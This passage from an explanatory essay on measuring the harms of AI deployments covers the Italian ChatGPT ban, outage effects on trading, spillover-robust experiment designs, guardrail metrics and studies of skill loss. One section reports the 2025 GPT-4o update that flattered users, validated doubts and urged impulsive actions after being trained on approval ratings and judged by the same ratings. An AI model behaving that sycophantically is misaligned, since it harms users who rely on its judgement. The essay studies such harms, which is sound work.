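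All three studies probably overstate their precision. Their standard errors treat users as independent, but there was only one ban, and anything else that happened in Italy that month could have affected thousands of users at once. A placebo test that treated each country as one unit could not give a P value below 0.25, because it would compare only Italy and three other countries. The longer study is the most convincing because it covers the whole ban and checks eight weeks of earlier trends. Even so, it is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped novices. The 2024 paper's evidence that ChatGPT harmed them is also weak.

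Bonabi and colleagues also state that access to ChatGPT increases knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. But this figure compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. Knowledge sharing did not clearly change during the ban, so the claim is poorly supported.

The researchers checked whether VPNs had affected their results by looking only at the first week, assuming few people had switched to a VPN by then. But the synthetic control estimates show that VPN searches jumped most on the first working day.

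Bertomeu and colleagues found that, after the ban, Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or assist lost about 9% of their value relative to less exposed ones, allowing for changes at similar European companies. Four weeks without a chatbot can't explain such a large loss. A company worth 20 times its annual profit would lose less than 0.4% of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks (4/52/20). Investors may have feared stricter regulation in the long run, or something else may have hurt these companies.

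In a better comparison from the same paper, financial analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same Italian company. News about the company would have affected both groups, so it is less likely to explain the difference.

### ChatGPT outages and stock trading

Outages are shorter than bans but more frequent, and they occur on different days. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that trading in American shares fell during ChatGPT outages. Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from Singapore Management University, that the three studied eight outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume was about 10% below average. The fall was clear only after about half an hour, which suggests that investors were using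 ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The fall was also larger for companies that had just released news.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 and focused on retail investors, who trade for themselves rather than for an institution. For 2,340 stocks, it compared each five-minute period of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Retail trading volume fell by 5.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 10%.

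| During outages | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | −2.5% |
| Volatility of share prices | −9.0% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

Share prices also moved together less. The paper concludes that ChatGPT gives many people similar advice, so their mistakes no longer cancel out and the market becomes less stable. If this is right, testing individual answers could not reveal this side effect, because each answer might be reasonable on its own.

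Cheng and colleagues also found that prices varied less during outages, but they interpret this more favourably. They think that ChatGPT helps investors trade on real information, and that prices move less without it because less information reaches the market.

Later prices can help distinguish the two explanations, because a price change based on real information should last, while an overreaction should reverse. He found that when ChatGPT was working, heavy retail selling preceded price falls that reversed within three days, but heavy buying showed no such reversal. Cheng and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run, and they found larger falls in trading in the shares of companies with more short-term institutional investors. Both explanations could be true if ChatGPT informs some professionals while pushing amateurs towards the same mistakes.

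The evidence for herding among amateur investors is still preliminary. The study has over 1.5 million observations but only 21 outages, and its stated limitations include having no data on what investors asked ChatGPT or which of them used it.

### What a few hours without AI can measure

Researchers can use an outage to measure how much people depend on a system in the short run, but people may just wait for it to return. Suppose investors usually make 1,000 trades an hour but make only 900 an hour during a two-hour outage. If they make the missing 200 trades later that afternoon, trading falls by 10% during the outage, but the total for the day doesn't change.

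People also have no time to adapt to an outage. If ChatGPT were unavailable for a few months, investors could switch to another chatbot, subscribe to a research service or go back to reading company reports themselves. Estimates based on outages can therefore exaggerate how much investors would lose during a longer absence.

An outage, like the removal of X's algorithm, does not undo a deployment's lasting effects. A person who began trading because a chatbot made it seem easy still has a trading account while the chatbot is down.

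The outages provide some evidence that ChatGPT affects markets within minutes or hours. But we can't use them to tell whether markets are less stable than they would be if chatbots had never existed, because without chatbots, amateur investors might all follow the same tips on social media.

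## Handling effects that spread to the comparison group

If chatbot users move share prices, they also affect investors who have never used a chatbot, so those investors can't show what the market would have been like without chatbots. The same problem can arise in every design described so far, including a lottery, because assigning people at random doesn't stop one group from affecting the other later.

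Writing an effect as Y(1) − Y(0) assumes that there is no such interference, so that only a person's own assignment matters:

Y_i(z₁, z₂, …, z_n) = Y_i(z_i)

### An AI that only moves jobs around

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 jobs, and a random half of the applicants get an AI that writes application letters. Employers prefer the AI's polished letters but don't create any extra jobs. They hire 120 applicants with the AI and 80 without it.

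The hiring rates are 24% and 16%, so an ordinary experiment shows a gain of 8 percentage points. But 20% of applicants would get a job if nobody had the AI, and 20% would if everyone did. Let Y(z, p) be the average outcome for people with assignment z when a share p of the market has the AI. The experiment then involves three different effects:

| Effect | Definition | In the example (percentage points) |
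|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Y(1, 0.5) − Y(0, 0.5) | 24 − 16 = +8 |
| Spillover effect on applicants without the AI | Y(0, 0.5) − Y(0, 0) | 16 − 20 = −4 |
| Total effect of giving everyone the AI | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 20 − 20 = 0 |

Comparing the two groups gives only the direct effect. When the number of jobs is fixed and a share p of people have the AI, a gap of g between the groups consists of a gain of (1 − p)g for people with the AI and a loss of pg for people without it.

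A small pilot doesn't solve the problem. In the example, applicants with the AI are 1.5 times as likely to be hired as the others. If that ratio held and only 10 of the 1,000 applicants had the AI, each of them would have a 29.9% chance of being hired, and everyone else would have a 19.9% chance. The control group would lose almost nothing, but the estimated effect would be 10 points and the total effect would still be zero.

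### Control groups that use AI anyway

Paskov and colleagues call it contamination when control participants get hold of AI themselves. One of their interviewees expected far more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group probably can't obtain the drug.

Contamination makes both benefits and harms look too small. If a homework chatbot lowers exam scores by 5 points, and 40% of the control pupils use a similar one, the comparison shows a loss of only 3 points.

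*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) has this problem. It studies a tool that writes cover letters, which the freelance job site Freelancer.com launched in April 2023 for workers on its more expensive membership plans. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so workers on the cheaper plans could already get letters from a chatbot. The study therefore estimates the effect of a convenient built-in tool, which is probably smaller than the effect of AI-written letters in general.

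Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, monitoring AI use and offering an amnesty afterwards to people who admit to cheating. Some would then exclude those people from the analysis. That can bring back selection bias, because rule-breakers may be more enthusiastic about AI or struggling more with the task. It is safer to keep everyone and divide the difference in average outcomes between the groups by the difference in their AI uptake, as in an encouragement design. This requires the forbidden AI to have much the same effect as the one being tested.

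Colleagues can also pass prompts, templates and finished work to the comparison group, which usually shrinks the estimate too. This may have happened in the Penda Health trial, where both groups worked in the same clinics.

But the bias goes the other way if the AI creates work for people who don't have it. Suppose an assistant raises programmers' output from 10 tasks a week to 11, while colleagues without it spend so long reviewing the extra code that their output falls from 10 to 9. Comparing the two groups gives a gain of 2 tasks a week per programmer, although the total output of a team split evenly between them hasn't changed.

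### Competition for the same jobs

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a 2021 experiment on an online labour market in which half of 480,948 new jobseekers were randomly offered software that improved their spelling, grammar and style. Those with the software were 8% more likely to be hired (uncertainty range 3% to 13%). The researchers could not measure whether these jobseekers took jobs from the comparison group, but they expected this effect to be small because newcomers compete with established workers.

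If most of the displaced workers were already established, the comparison between the two groups of newcomers would be fairly accurate. But it would still overstate the benefit to workers as a whole, because the experiment didn't include the established workers who lost jobs. The researchers suggest that this shift of jobs to newcomers might even be welcome, given how hard it is for them to get started.

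Displacement could account for most of the estimated effect on Freelancer.com. Access to the tool raised the chance that an application led to a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by an estimated 0.43 percentage points, from an average of about 7%, though the result was significant only at the 10% level. Workers with access sent 84.9% of the applications, so if the total number of callbacks was fixed, their callback rate rose by only 0.06 points and the rate for workers without access fell by 0.37. Cui, Dias and Ye found no change in overall hiring after the launch, which is consistent with displacement, but they call that result preliminary.

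The tool may also have made cover letters less useful to employers. After the launch, the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the worker got a callback fell by 51%. Callbacks became slightly more correlated with workers' review scores, which favours people who already have a record on the site.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same site to simulate a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often than in the market before language models, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how workers and employers behave. An experiment that randomised individual workers would be unlikely to detect such a change, because employers who can't tell which letters are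 AI-written become more sceptical of every good letter, including those from the control group.

### People who never use the system

An AI system can also harm people on the other side of a market from its users. In 2023, a labour platform offered AI-written first drafts of job advertisements to a random group of new employers. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports that these employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but did not make more hires. Their advertisements were less informative. Some employers only wanted to see who was available, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*. Wiles and Horton estimate that jobseekers' losses per advertisement were six times as large as employers' time savings.

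A study of employers alone would have overstated the tool's benefits, even if it had measured the effect on employers perfectly. Wiles and Horton could detect the harm because the platform also recorded applications. In an earlier draft, *More, but Worse* (2024), they counted 106,565 more applications to the treatment group's advertisements. But some of these may have replaced applications to the control group's advertisements, in which case the comparison overstates the harm by counting diverted effort as extra effort.

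Jobseekers may also change their behaviour when they learn that others are using AI. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes an experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, in which participation was about a quarter lower when they were told that AI would do the matching. If every employer disclosed AI matching, the drop might be smaller, because jobseekers who stayed away would leave less competition for the rest.

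### Recommendation algorithms that share data

Recommendation algorithms learn from what users click on. In an ordinary A/B test, the old and new algorithms often both learn from everyone's clicks, so each group's recommendations depend partly on the other group's algorithm. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. In the simplest version of their model, it is approximately:

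bias = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j w_ij (γ₀ − γ₁)

N is the number of users, and w_ij is how strongly user j's data influence user i's recommendations. γ₀ and γ₁ are the improvements from data collected by the old and new algorithms, respectively. If the old algorithm collects more useful data, the new one benefits from it and looks too good. If the new algorithm collects more useful data, its advantage looks too small.

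Similarly, a test can understate harm when both algorithms use shared data. Suppose users see 10 harmful posts per 1,000 if everyone has the old algorithm and 16 if everyone has the new one. Of the 6 extra posts, 2 come from how the new algorithm ranks posts, and 4 come from what it learns about which harmful posts hold people's attention. In a test with half the users on each algorithm, the learning has half its full effect but reaches both groups, adding 2 harmful posts per 1,000 to each. Control users then see 12 and treated users see 14, so the test shows an increase of 2 instead of 6.

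Brennan and colleagues looked for this bias in a test that randomised countries on a large recommendation system. The new algorithm promoted recently published content in a quarter of the test. Users in control countries also engaged more with recent content if their tastes overlapped strongly with those of users in treated countries. Shared data would produce this pattern, but the result is a correlation across countries, and the researchers don't consider it rigorous proof.

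One remedy is to train each algorithm only on data from its own group. Both algorithms then have less data than after a full launch, which may reduce one's performance more than the other's, especially if its group is smaller. Companies can at least compare groups of equal size and leave everyone else out of the analysis.

### Randomising whole markets or both sides

If jobseekers never applied outside their own city, researchers could give the AI to everyone in some randomly chosen cities and nobody in the others, then estimate the total effect from the difference in average outcomes. This method, cluster randomisation, is less precise than randomising the same number of individuals because people in the same city tend to have similar outcomes, which inflates the variance (the design effect). It also fails if the clusters aren't separate. Freelancers on a global website have no local market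 to randomise, and even the countries in Brennan and colleagues' test influenced one another.

Platforms can also randomise both sides of a market. *Regression Adjustments for Double Randomization in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) gives an example with 4 buyers and 8 sellers, in which half of each are treated. Suppose an AI feature works only when both the buyer and the seller are treated. The 32 possible pairs then fall into four equal groups:

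| | Treated seller | Untreated seller |
|---|---|---|
| Treated buyer | 8 pairs with the AI | 8 pairs without the AI |
| Untreated buyer | 8 pairs without the AI | 8 pairs without the AI |

The pairs in the right-hand column all lack the AI, so any systematic difference between them must come from what treated buyers do elsewhere. For example, if treated buyers spend less with untreated sellers than other buyers do, the AI is probably diverting sales. The method assumes that effects spread only through a shared buyer or seller, so it would miss a change in prices across the whole market.

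Bloom and Moore (2026) registered a simpler version of two-sided randomisation in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*. A large technology company gave a random group of its sales and support staff AI tools, including assistants that listen to calls and suggest what to say. Customers may speak to several employees, so poor AI advice in one call could make the next call harder for an employee without AI. The company therefore randomised customers together with employees, so that each customer deals only with staff who have the AI or only with staff who don't.

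This design lets researchers study harm to customers, and the planned outcomes include customers' satisfaction and the success of their businesses. The design doesn't stop employees from sharing tips across groups. Some customers may also compete with each other. If the AI helps one customer's business take sales from another in the control group, the comparison will overstate the benefit. The registration is dated May 2026, after the experiment's main period in 2024 and 2025, so it can't guarantee that the researchers chose their outcomes before anyone had seen results.

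### Two-stage experiments

A two-stage experiment first randomises the share of people in each market who get the AI, then randomises which people get it. Hudgens and Halloran set out the statistical theory in 2008. In the invented results below, the AI again helps applicants get jobs that would otherwise have gone to others, but it also leads to so many applications that some employers give up on hiring.

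| Share of the city's applicants with the AI | Hired, with AI | Hired, without AI | Hired, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 18% | 19.75% |
| 50% | 23% | 16% | 19.5% |
| 75% | 21% | 14% | 19.25% |
| 100% | 19% | | 19% |

In every city with both groups, applicants with the AI are 7 percentage points more likely to be hired than applicants without it. The spillover effect, measured by comparing applicants without the AI across cities, grows from −2 to −6 points. The total effect is −1 point (19 − 20).

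This design needs many markets. Suppose each row represents 20 cities, and hiring rates among cities with the same share have a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the total effect is then 3 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.95 points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.9, so even an experiment in 100 cities couldn't establish that the AI was harmful.

The best-known experiment of this kind did not involve AI. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied a French programme in which private agencies helped unemployed young graduates to find work. They randomly assigned 235 local labour markets to offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible jobseekers. These are the results after eight months for people who had no job at the start:

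| Comparison | Difference in the share with a stable job (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Offered help, compared with others in the same areas | +2.5 |
| Not offered help in those areas, compared with areas where nobody was | −2.1 |
| Offered help, compared with areas where nobody was | +0.4 |

The last difference was not statistically significant, so most of the apparent benefit may have come from the control group's losses. Those losses are also uncertain, since the −2.1 figure was significant only at the 10% level.

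The experiment also couldn't show whether displacement grew with the share of people offered help. Eligible graduates made up 19% of young jobseekers, so raising the share of them offered help from 25% to 75% changed the share of all young jobseekers with an offer by only 9.5 points, and only about a third of those offered help enrolled. Crépon and colleagues had no data on ineligible jobseekers, who may have lost jobs too. They found stronger displacement where jobs were scarce, so a job-search AI that seems harmless in a boom may do more damage in a recession.

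Researchers have found similar problems in experiments with online job advice. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, varied the share of unemployed people in each region who received information on vacancies and suggestions of other occupations to try. In regions where fewer than half received the advice, it raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5%. But according to a summary of the research, competition for the same vacancies can undermine these gains when everyone receives the advice. A successful small pilot would therefore have poorly predicted the effect of a national launch.

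### Switching the AI on and off for everyone

A switchback experiment turns an AI system on and off at random times for a whole market. The system is on or off for everyone at once, so there is no separate control group for the treated group to affect. One city can provide hundreds of comparisons in a few weeks.

The main difficulty is carryover from one period to the next. Suppose a delivery company tests an AI that assigns orders to couriers, turning it on or off at random each hour with equal probability. In the long run, 10% of orders would be late with the AI and 14% without it. But backlogs carry over into the next hour, so the late rate in the first 20 minutes of each hour depends on the previous hour's setting. The setting changes half the time, so on average a sixth of each hour reflects the wrong system. The measured late rates are therefore 10.7% with the AI and 13.3% without it,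 and the AI seems to prevent 2.7 late orders per 100 instead of 4.

The company could discard the first 20 minutes of each hour but would lose a third of its data. Longer periods would also reduce the bias but give fewer comparisons. Brennan and colleagues add that a switchback exposes a large share of users at once, which companies may find unacceptable if the new system could be harmful.

Slow harm is almost impossible to detect by switching the AI on and off. If the AI puts so much pressure on couriers that they start to quit after several months, the company will be equally short of couriers whether the AI is on or off. A two-stage experiment could detect the shortage if it lasted long enough and couriers didn't move between cities.

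### Harms that one company cannot measure

A company can randomise its own users, staff and markets, but not its competitors. Suppose ten shops each test an AI advertising tool and find that it raises sales by 5%. If all the extra customers come from the other nine shops, nobody will gain once every shop has the tool, and all ten will be paying for it. Each shop's estimate may still be accurate for the case where only that shop adopts the tool.

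A company also can't create a control group for a change that has already affected everyone. Freelancer.com could have removed its letter-writing tool from randomly chosen job categories, but workers would still have had ChatGPT, and employers would still have had reason to distrust good letters.

Other harms fall on people whose outcomes the company never records, such as publishers who lose visitors to Google's summaries. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites research by Demirci and colleagues, who found that after generative AI arrived, job posts for automatable writing and coding work fell by 21% compared with more manual work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI could withhold ChatGPT from random users and ask whether they hired more freelancers,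 but it would not learn how much the remaining work paid or how many freelancers had given up.

To study these harms, researchers need data from outside the company, such as records from freelance platforms or tax authorities. Even then, they may have no unaffected group. The 21% figure comes from comparing two kinds of freelance work. If displaced writers move into the less exposed kind and push down pay there, the comparison group is worse off too.

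## Choosing outcomes that can show harm

A randomised experiment can show only the harms that somebody chose to measure, such as the visits publishers lost to Google's summaries. In April 2025, OpenAI's A/B test correctly showed that users liked the sycophantic update to ChatGPT, but it did not show that the update was harmful.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the four kinds of test that the company ran before launching an update:

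| Test | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
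| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports the safety result and further details of the A/B test. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Users in the test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version validated users in over-the-top language and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI launched it anyway because the test results were good.

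The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

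The A/B test correctly showed that users preferred the new version, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged it by the same kind of ratings. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a measure of approval, whether or not its users are better off. A guardrail metric therefore needs to be one that the developer did not train the model to improve.

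Even if the A/B test had measured sycophancy, it might have understated the problem. The control group presumably had the late-March version, which OpenAI later restored. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and that version would be one of them. The test would then have measured only the increase in sycophancy over an already sycophantic model.

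OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give expert testers more influence, let volunteers try some updates early, improve its offline and A/B tests, and announce even subtle changes. Its first statement blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

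People can remain satisfied with a product that harms them, and frequent use doesn't show that it helps them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful, but users may also return because they have become dependent on it. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That may be a reasonable business target, but the number of daily users can't be used to check for harm, since it could also rise if more people became dependent.

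### Building a list of guardrail metrics

To make a useful list of outcomes, the researcher starts from what the system produces. For each kind of output, they ask what people might do differently because of it, who else that would affect and where the change would be visible. For the GPT-4o update, the list might have included how often the model endorsed a bad plan, how many people talked to it for several hours a day and whether they saw less of their friends.

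Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, wrote down such paths before a French trial of daily personal conversations with a chatbot:

| What the conversations might change | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people think about their problems | They reflect on them and get support | They dwell on them | Life satisfaction, loneliness, happiness and depression |
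| How they spend their time | They feel more able to see other people | The chatbot replaces other people | Meals eaten alone, meetings with friends and relatives |
| How they handle conflicts | They repair the relationship | The chatbot takes their side and reinforces a grievance | Satisfaction with partner, family and friends |

Each outcome can move in either direction, so the list doesn't favour one answer. The plan also covers how pleasant the conversations were and how much money people would want for giving up AI for a week. Neither is a good guardrail on its own. Fréget and colleagues point out that people might come to value AI more even if their wellbeing did not improve.

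The list of outcomes should include effects on people who never use the system. The French trial asked participants how satisfied they were with their partners, but did not ask the partners. FutureEd describes an experiment in Turkey that did measure effects on non-users, reported in a draft paper titled "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching". It followed 193 teachers and their more than 2,800 pupils. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, thinks that teachers used AI to replace their own work on lesson plans and homework, and that the resulting material was not good enough. A survey of how much time the teachers saved would have missed any harm to their pupils.

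Researchers should then register the outcomes by publishing a dated list before they have any results. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, registered theirs on 3 January 2026, and the conversations began on 26 January. Without such a list, a company that tracks 30 outcomes could report only those that look harmless, and a critic could report only the worst. A company that wants to keep its metrics private can still record them internally, along with the amount of harm that would stop a launch.

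### The cost of testing many outcomes

A longer list is more likely to include a real harm, but it also produces more false alarms. If an AI has no effect on anything, each test at the usual 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance of at least one false alarm in k independent tests is:

1 − 0.95^k

If a deployment has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, and each gets a two-sided test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Some of these false alarms would suggest a benefit. The chance of at least one false sign of harm is 1 − 0.975^20, or 40%. Both figures are lower when the outcomes are related, as loneliness and life satisfaction usually are. If all 20 outcomes were copies of the same one, the chance of a false alarm would be 5%.

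The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the outcomes are related, but it makes real effects harder to detect. The table shows the cost for an effect that a study would detect 80% of the time if it tested only one outcome:

| Outcomes tested | P value needed | Chance of detecting the effect | Extra participants needed to restore 80% |
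|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | None |
| 5 | 0.01 | 59% | 49% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 41% | 90% |

With 20 outcomes, the study would miss this effect more than half the time. That may be acceptable when a company wants to advertise a benefit, because a false claim would mislead customers. It is harder to justify for guardrails, since missing a real harm is often worse than investigating a false one. Testing a short list of the most plausible and serious harms loses less power than testing a long list.

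Fréget and colleagues chose a correction that loses less statistical power, the Romano–Wolf procedure, which repeatedly resamples the study's data to account for correlations between outcomes. They planned to apply it separately to three families of outcomes: five measures of wellbeing, four of relationships and support, and three of time spent alone or with others. With 12 independent tests and no correction, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Correcting within each family reduces it to about 14% (1 − 0.95³) if the families are independent.

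A company that can easily run another experiment could first test every outcome without correction, then repeat the experiment for any outcome that got significantly worse. If each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real harm, both will detect it 64% of the time, compared with 41% for a single experiment with the Bonferroni correction. If the deployment affects none of 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm in both experiments is about 1% (1 − (1 − 0.025²)^20). However, the second experiment exposes more users to something that may be hurting them.

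### Taking the AI away

Loss of skill is easy to miss while people still have the AI. A pupil who copies a chatbot's answers may get excellent homework marks and then do badly in the exam. In a withdrawal test, researchers give the AI to a randomly chosen group, later take it away, and compare that group's unaided performance with that of people who never had it. This estimates Y(on, off) − Y(off, off), the lasting effect of past use.

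*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the study took place in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. All three then took a test without a chatbot.

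KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the textbook group:

| | Practice problems solved | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

A school that tracked only practice scores would have considered both chatbots a success. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm to learning, but pupils who used it scored no better on the test despite a 127% gain in practice.

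*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect after only 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. A randomly chosen group could ask for help from GPT-5, which already had the solution to each problem. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of low persistence.

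| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 307 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved without help: AI group | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved without help: control group | 73% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped: AI group | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped: control group | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 41 of the 163 control participants and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions.

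The second experiment fixed this with a pretest that everyone took without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant (P = 0.02). The difference in skipping was not statistically significant (P = 0.24). The reading experiment found both effects, but in a much smaller sample. The evidence that people performed worse without the AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gave up more easily.

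In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%. The 12% who said they never used the assistant solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although neither group had any help from AI. Those who ignored the assistant were probably better at fractions or more motivated, even though the groups had done about equally well on three easy pretest problems. Similar differences may explain part of the low score among those who asked for answers.

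The test also came right after the practice, and participants earned the same amount however they answered, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts or whether it would appear when people have a reason to try hard.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found a benefit instead. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-4o or other generative AI. Everyone took a test without AI immediately afterwards and another about a week later.

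On the first test, students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On the second they scored 5.1 points higher, so about three quarters of the gain remained. Only 68% of those with access used AI. If access affected scores only through use, the first gain was about 9.9 points among those who used it (6.7 / 0.68). A week later, when students wrote a second essay without AI, those who had had access also wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. AI access increased rule-breaking on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

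The type of task may explain why the studies disagree. Pupils learn fractions by working through problems, and they get less practice when a chatbot supplies the answers. Contractor and Reyes's students needed to understand new facts, and they most often asked the AI to explain something. Those with access spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. Students who mainly sought explanations kept their test gains, whereas those who had the AI do the work lost their early gains in essay quality. But the students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one. The results of a withdrawal test on one kind of task may not apply to another.

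### Doctors' unaided skill

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of skill loss at work, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The study did not randomise which doctors had experience with AI. It measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

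In examinations without AI, this share fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives a 95% interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It also warns that other trends, the season or a change in the patients could explain the result. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the later patients were men, who have more. A clear decline remained after adjustment for age and sex.

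Workload is another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the clinics adopted the AI, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*). He also questioned whether doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose skill within three months. A comparison with similar clinics that had not adopted the AI could have shown whether detection was falling anyway. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors described it as a way to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

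If the loss is real, it could also make the AI look too good in trials, as in the earlier example of the radiologists. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the unaided detection rate of the doctors in those trials had already fallen by 6 points, their rate with AI would be only about 2 points above their original rate.

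Later studies have not confirmed the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before the AI period and 30.0% after it. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before and 27.2% after (odds ratio 0.93, 0.76 to 1.12). A three-year Japanese study also found no decline in unaided detection, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, but the study covered a single centre and some of the AI's developers took part in the research.

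The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors still had it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. But their study had no comparison group either, and the less experienced doctors were still learning. The first and last phases were an average of 17 months apart, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. A stronger study would give the AI to a randomly chosen group of doctors for several months, then switch it off and compare them with doctors who had never had it.

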